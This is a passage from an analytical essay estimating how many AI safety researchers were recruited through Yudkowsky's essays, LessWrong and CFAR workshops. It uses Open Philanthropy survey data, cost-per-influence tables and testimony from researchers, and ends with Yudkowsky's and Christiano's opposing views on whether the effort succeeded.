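Yudkowsky's writings ranked in the top group, along with 80,000 Hours (a charity that gives career advice), the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Bostrom and the philosopher Peter Singer. CFAR and LessWrong were in a second group, which matched the top group on some measures and did worse on others. Respondents were supposed to rate LessWrong separately from the essays Yudkowsky had published there, so their ratings of the bet's influence fall under several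 headings.

Each of these influences received less than a tenth of all the points. On the open question, at most 15 of the 217 people (7%) named CFAR among their four most important items, which still put it fourth among everything Rose could classify. About half the answers had no clear connection with effective altruism or the rationality community. For example, some people credited a supportive family or character traits they thought they had always had.

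Rose counted ten of the 34 influences as part of the rationality community. Respondents also said that these had hindered them, or that they felt negatively about them, more often than they did for the other influences, though there were exceptions.

About a quarter of the survey's respondents first learned of the ideas through a friend, partner or relative, which was the most common introduction. The share who first found them through the Harry Potter novel or LessWrong was somewhat higher than among effective altruists whom another organisation surveyed the same year.

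### What the influence cost

Open Philanthropy also compared the points with what organisations had spent. Habryka (2024) published some of the results in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* while raising money for LessWrong, which he runs.

| Organisation | Approximate cost per weighted point, 2020 |
|---|---|
| SPARC | $9 |
| LessWrong since 2017 | $46 |
| 80,000 Hours | $88 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum | $223 |
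| CFAR | $273 |

On these figures, CFAR paid about three times as much as 80,000 Hours for the same amount of influence, and six times as much as LessWrong. A workshop needs a house, a cook and a dozen staff and volunteers, while a website can serve another thousand readers for almost nothing.

SPARC, the cheapest by far, is a summer programme in applied rationality for mathematically gifted teenagers. It comes closest to the institute's 2012 plan of starting with mathematical talent. But volunteers do most of the work, and the $9 doesn't include the value of their time. Because the programme is small, one more or one fewer admired graduate could also change its score a great deal.

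LessWrong's $46 understates the cost of the whole bet because it omits the years Yudkowsky spent on the essays. The site had also changed by the period the figure covers. Habryka writes that in 2017 it took more than 200 hours to learn the field of AI alignment (making an AI's goals match its designers' intentions) from public writing, if it was possible at all. By 2020 he thought 20 to 30 hours with the best posts on LessWrong would give people a workable start. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said that the associated AI Alignment Forum had improved the field's teaching materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10. Some of the respondents who credited LessWrong were therefore crediting it for teaching them about AI, which they could also have learned from an ordinary textbook.

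Open Philanthropy repeated the survey in 2023, with about 350 respondents. This time it asked people to choose up to four influences from a list. Habryka published part of the results, rounded to the nearest five.

| Influence | People who named it |
|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 |
| University groups | 90 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 70 |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 |
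| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky | 40 |

So about 13% of respondents named Yudkowsky's writing. Between 13% and 24% named his writing, the rest of LessWrong, or both, depending on how much the two groups overlapped. Either figure is impressive for essays that Yudkowsky had mostly finished fourteen years before. Still, almost three times as many people named 80,000 Hours, which tells readers openly that AI risk is important and suggests jobs.

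Habryka divided the mentions by the organisations' budgets and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for LessWrong and its parent organisation, Lightcone, and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours. Both figures work out to roughly $150,000 for each person who mentioned the organisation. Habryka made the calculation while appealing for donations, but he also called it an abuse of numbers and said it showed only that Lightcone could compete with the best alternatives.

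### CFAR's own count

CFAR tried to count its successes itself. In May 2016 it asked all its alumni whether its work had increased the good they were doing, and if so, what they now did differently and how CFAR had contributed. In June 2017 it sent a revised questionnaire with more room for explanation. Staff read the answers and classified each person by hand (CFAR 2017). They also interviewed some alumni whose work seemed especially important.

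One reader of the results counted 159 alumni whose expected impact had increased, and about 22 with a very high impact whose path CFAR had affected. The reader asked what "affected" meant. It could mean only that the person said CFAR had made a difference, or there might have been a stricter test. CFAR was also judging its own work, and people who have enjoyed a workshop tend to describe it generously. But the count could also have missed alumni who changed career and ignored the questionnaire.

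Neither number is a count of AI safety researchers. An alumnus could also have increased their impact by giving more to charity or organising a local group. The 22 are a better guide to how many people CFAR moved into important work, though some of them may not have been researchers either.

Estimating the rate requires knowing how many people attended. CFAR had about 1,900 participants at its longer programmes between 2012 and 2020. If they came at a steady pace, about 1,200 had attended by June 2017. If they had all paid the full fee of $3,900, the total would be $4.7 million, which is a rough estimate of what the workshops cost. Fees never covered all of CFAR's costs, so the last column of the table doubles that amount. The doubling is a guess, and so is the bottom row's assumption that half of the 22 would have ended up doing the same work without CFAR.

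| Who counts | People | Share of guests | Cost each, workshops only | Cost each, costs doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any increase in expected impact | 159 | 13% | $29,000 | $59,000 |
| Very high impact and affected by CFAR | 22 | 1.8% | $213,000 | $425,000 |
| Half of these | 11 | 0.9% | $425,000 | $851,000 |

The cost per recruit therefore varies almost thirtyfold, depending on the definition and assumptions. Even $851,000 might be reasonable for a researcher who works for thirty years on a problem that could kill everybody, while $29,000 would be wasted if the person only felt more effective. At most one or two guests in a hundred became the kind of person most of CFAR's donors were hoping for.

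MIRI's hiring can't have raised the rate much. Salamon recalls in *What's going on at CFAR?* that some guests moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work at MIRI, but doesn't say how many. MIRI's whole staff stayed below fifty in those years, so even with some turnover, its hires can account for only a few percent of CFAR's guests.

Open Philanthropy said it funded CFAR in the hope that workshops would bring talented people into contact with effective altruism and lead them to more useful careers. It also noted CFAR's interest in finding people to work on AI risk. Improving people's reasoning was not its main reason for the grants, so a workshop could satisfy a funder with those aims without teaching anything, as long as the right people met there.

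Open Philanthropy's later withdrawal from this kind of work is equally poor evidence of how many researchers it produced. In 2023 it gave LessWrong's parent organisation $2,590,000 over two years for the website and for exploring new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for its other activities, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure general support 2023* (Open Philanthropy, 2023). Good Ventures, which funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, then decided to stop funding rationality community building. Habryka attributes the decision to concern that such grants might damage the reputation of Good Ventures' founder, Dustin Moskovitz. He says most of the staff who worked on AI safety still thought LessWrong well worth funding. He had an obvious interest in that explanation, but an Open Philanthropy grantmaker publicly agreed that the site had been strongly positive for the field.

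### What people say changed their minds

Nate Soares was a software engineer at Google before he joined MIRI in 2014, and he became its director a year later. In his 2014 essay "On saving the world", he wrote that he had resolved as a teenager to save the world. For years he planned to do this by redesigning how people govern themselves, but after finding LessWrong he decided that AI risk was more pressing. He is the best example of what Yudkowsky hoped for, a capable stranger who read the essays and then took up the research. But the essays only changed his choice of problem. He already wanted to devote his life to something enormous, an ambition that few people who read about probability share.

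CFAR's workshops played some part in the founding of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns and makes grants to reduce risks from powerful technologies. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, has said that four of its five founders were CFAR alumni. He said that meeting so many talented people who wanted to make the world more rational gave him confidence that the new organisation could succeed, but he doesn't mention any improvement in his reasoning.

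One of those founders, Victoria Krakovna, later became a safety researcher at DeepMind. *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (CFAR, 2017) includes her and compares what alumni did with guesses at what they would have done otherwise. CFAR picked the cases from alumni who were already working on existential risk, so they can show how a workshop might affect someone's career but not how often that happened.

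Evan Hubinger, who worked at MIRI and then at the AI company Anthropic, has described a smaller change, in which a LessWrong post influenced what he worked on. In the post, published in 2018, Alex Zhu answered common questions about the researcher Paul Christiano's plan for making AI safe, which many people found hard to follow. Hubinger said that reading it was the first time he felt he understood the whole plan, and that the post was a major reason he came to work on it.

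The last example is the group of people who joined the field after Yudkowsky published a bleak essay in April 2022. In it he argued that humanity would probably fail to solve the alignment problem, and that people should at least try to improve the odds. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, later said he wouldn't be surprised if most people who entered the field over the following year did so mainly because of the essay. Newcomers had told him that they hadn't realised how bad things looked, or had assumed MIRI was dealing with the problem.

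Wentworth was guessing from occasional conversations, and ChatGPT also drew many people's attention to AI when it appeared in the middle of that year. But if he is even partly right, a direct appeal recruited people whom years of indirect appeals had not. Those who thought MIRI was dealing with the problem already believed the problem was real. Yudkowsky had worried most about that step of the plan, but they went no further because nobody had told them they were needed. The essays and workshops may have helped create that audience, but a plain request for help could have put more of them to work much sooner.

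### Other ways into the field

80,000 Hours made such a request in 2015, when it decided that AI safety was short of technical researchers and published a guide to the career. 80,000 Hours (2016) reported that the guide had received over 8,000 views and that the organisation had identified 46 people who had studied a relevant subject, worried about existential risk, wanted to enter the field and had changed their plans because of its advice. That is about twice CFAR's 22, but wanting to become a researcher is a much weaker criterion than being one. Some of the 46 may also have been worried about existential risk because they had read LessWrong, in which case both organisations could truthfully count them.

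University groups were another productive source. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, they accounted for 65% to 75% of the influence of all local groups, and Rose found that four of them, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, had 40% to 55% of the total. A student who joins one of these groups can talk to the same people every week for three years. Habryka thinks newcomers usually need something like this. He estimates that people who eventually contribute to LessWrong take three or four years to start after discovering it, with a lot of in-person conversation in between.

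Bostrom's *Superintelligence* seems to have influenced mainly people who had already heard of the subject. His writings were in the top group for influence in 2020, but fewer respondents had first met the ideas through them than through a class at school or university, and classes introduced only 4%. Others learned Bostrom's argument second-hand from the popular blog Wait But Why. The book could help a worried student choose AI as a career, or give a professor something respectable to assign, even if it wasn't the first thing either had read on the subject.

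The ways people found effective altruism changed as the movement grew. In an early survey, the most common places where people had first heard of it were LessWrong (Yudkowsky's website), friends and Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. The organisers had advertised the survey on LessWrong, though, so they probably overcounted its readers. In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, 13.5% from 80,000 Hours and 13.1% from a book, article or blog post, and LessWrong had become a less common source. These figures suggest that a smaller share of the movement's newer members came through LessWrong, but they are only indirect evidence about researchers, because many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare.

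Academic computer scientists often came to AI safety for the research problems and the money. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial, and leading AI researchers signed it. Elon Musk, who had recommended Bostrom's book the summer before, said their agreement had persuaded him to give $10 million. That July, the institute announced in *$11M AI safety research program launched* that nearly 300 teams had applied and 37 would share about $7 million. Those 37 included teams led by Manuela Veloso, a past president of the main American association of AI researchers, and Thomas Dietterich, its president at the time. Dietterich, whose project required no knowledge of cognitive bias, proposed to study how a program could recognize a situation its designers never anticipated, and then act cautiously or ask a person for help.

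The routes overlap here too. CFAR could claim a share of all 37 teams, more than it had counted among its own most important alumni, if four of the five founders really were CFAR alumni, though Tegmark was already an established physicist with friends in many fields, and Musk and Bostrom did not need a workshop. The programme also passed some of the money back, recommending $111,757 for Salamon to teach "specialized rationality skills" to AI researchers and $88,050 for the summer programme SPARC, together just under 3% of the total.

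Later programmes taught the research itself. MATS, which began in 2021, pairs aspiring AI alignment researchers with experienced ones for a few months. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a survey of 72 people from its first four rounds, 78%, or about 56 people, were working on alignment. MATS picks applicants who already have the skills and want to do this work, so 78% overstates what the training achieved. For the same reason, the figure can't fairly be compared with the 1.8% for CFAR's guests, many of whom came to plan their lives better. A charity that wanted only researchers could still learn from the difference, because by 2021 there were enough willing applicants for a programme to select the best and teach alignment from the first day.

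### Who would have come anyway

The people in Open Philanthropy's sample were unusual long before they met any of these organisations. Rose found that 61% had studied at one of the world's top fifteen universities and 68% had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. 44% had been undergraduates at a top-fifteen university, compared with about 15% of effective altruists in general. People like this read widely and have friends who do the same, so they would probably have heard about AI risk eventually, even without these organisations.

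There is some direct evidence that many people had a second route into the movement. Thirteen respondents volunteered that they had come across two parts of it separately, such as LessWrong and GiveWell, and had learned only later that the two were connected. Rose suspected that the true number was much higher. Without LessWrong, one of these people might have arrived through GiveWell a year or two later. Arriving that much sooner could still have been valuable in 2008, when perhaps twenty people were working on AI risk, but it would matter much less in a field of several hundred.

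People are also unreliable about what influenced them. Rose looked closely at the answers of 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had named one organisation or author in the open question, then picked a different one as more important after seeing the list of 34. If their answers could change within one questionnaire, their guesses about how their lives would have gone without LessWrong can't be worth much.

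Stephen McAleese estimated from a count of staff at AI safety organisations that about 1,100 people worked in the field in 2025, some 600 of them in technical research. If the proportions in the 2023 survey hold for the technical researchers, between 77 and 146 of them would name Yudkowsky's writing or LessWrong among their four greatest influences. If half of those would have entered the field anyway, then as a rough estimate the essays and the website brought in 40 to 75 researchers who would not otherwise have come. CFAR would add a few dozen at most, and many of its recruits had also read the essays.

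Each step in this estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. The survey went to people whom Open Philanthropy admired, and it covered fields besides AI. The assumption that half would have come without the essays is only a convenient guess. The estimate also leaves out people who joined because an earlier recruit had hired or taught them, and anyone who worked on AI safety for a few years and left before 2025. Given these uncertainties, the bet produced probably more than a dozen and probably fewer than two hundred researchers who would otherwise have done something else.

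This is a good return on essays that cost a small charity about one salary for a few years, but it is a minority of the field. Most technical researchers in 2025 had probably entered the field through universities, career advice, friends or machine learning itself. The early recruits may have mattered out of proportion to their number, because the later routes needed people to write the guides and teach the newcomers. We can't tell from the surveys how much of the later growth depended on these early recruits.

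This evidence also doesn't show whether the bet produced researchers by improving their reasoning or by finding the right people. Soares says the essays redirected him, Tegmark says the alumni encouraged him, and Hubinger says a post explained something he wanted to understand. All three accounts could be correct even if nobody's judgement improved.

### People who went on to build AI

The institute's writing also attracted people who wanted to build the technology it warned about. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate general AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was well placed to know why OpenAI's founders had started it, and his account is plausible, though he was probably enjoying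 the irony and had reason to tease a man who was calling his company a danger to humanity. The funding story has more to do with the Singularity Summit, where DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel in 2010, than with the teaching of rationality.

Habryka counts this kind of influence partly as a success. He writes that ideas from LessWrong have clearly and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies, which he lists as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI. Leaders who have read about AI risk may take more precautions, but they may also have started their companies because the same essays convinced them that general AI was possible and would be the most important invention in history. Habryka, who was raising money for a project in the wider community, thinks that community has probably done about as much harm as good, and he isn't sure which is larger.

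Rationality teaching isn't alone in leading some people to work on AI capabilities rather than safety. A commenter on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* argued that 80,000 Hours was probably more responsible than any other single organisation for the many people from effective altruism who work on making AI more capable. Warning people that AI could soon outperform them at everything can also attract them to building it. Better planning skills can make the problem worse, as in the case of the former CFAR guest who came to regret studying how to contribute to AI capabilities.

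Open Philanthropy counted the others, but nobody has counted these people. Open Philanthropy could hardly have counted them through its surveys, because it invited people whose work it approved of. A simple count would also be misleading. One person who helps to start a leading AI company can change the speed of the whole industry, while most safety researchers, like most researchers, will have a modest effect. If the essays brought 60 people into safety research but also hastened the founding of OpenAI by a year, their author could reasonably regret writing them.

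### Yudkowsky's verdict

Yudkowsky doesn't think the bet gave him what he wanted. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", from June 2022, he listed about forty reasons why he expected advanced AI to kill everyone. Near the end he says he had known that he lacked the physical stamina to be a star researcher, and had tried very hard to find or create a replacement before his health got worse. After twenty-one years, he took the fact that he had to write the list himself as a sign that humanity "still has only one gamepiece that can do that".

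By his unusually strict standard, reading the document and agreeing with it could not make anyone a core alignment researcher. He wrote that such a person would have to be able to write it from nothing, without being prompted. Soares, Hubinger and the hundreds of others in the field barely count by this standard. It also means the essays failed in their purpose, because they taught people to follow his arguments when he needed people who could have found them without him.

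That is close to the distinction he had drawn in 2007 between learning how to think and learning what to think. If he was right in 2022, his readers had mostly learned what to think. But his test also became harder for his students to pass the more thoroughly he taught them, because once he had published most of the arguments, nobody could show that they would have thought of them independently.

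Christiano rejected the test two weeks later in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer". He agreed with much of the list and thought the danger was real. But he saw the document mostly as rhetoric and teaching, much of it collected from points people had already made, and he didn't think other researchers should have prioritized writing it. He argued that what looked important to Yudkowsky depended largely on Yudkowsky's own interests, so the fact that other researchers hadn't written the list was weak evidence of whether they could do useful research.

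Christiano has the stronger argument here, since a busy researcher may have many reasons for not writing a long list of ways AI could kill everyone. But this doesn't show that the field had enough good people, because Christiano's reply concerns whether others can contribute, and Yudkowsky's complaint is that none of them could solve the central problem. The surveys can't settle the question, because Open Philanthropy's weights record how promising people seemed to its advisers in 2020, and nobody yet knows whose research will turn out to matter. Karnofsky had asked the institute in 2011 for achievements that an outsider could recognise, and by 2022 Yudkowsky, who had placed the bet, was making a similar complaint about the people it had brought in.
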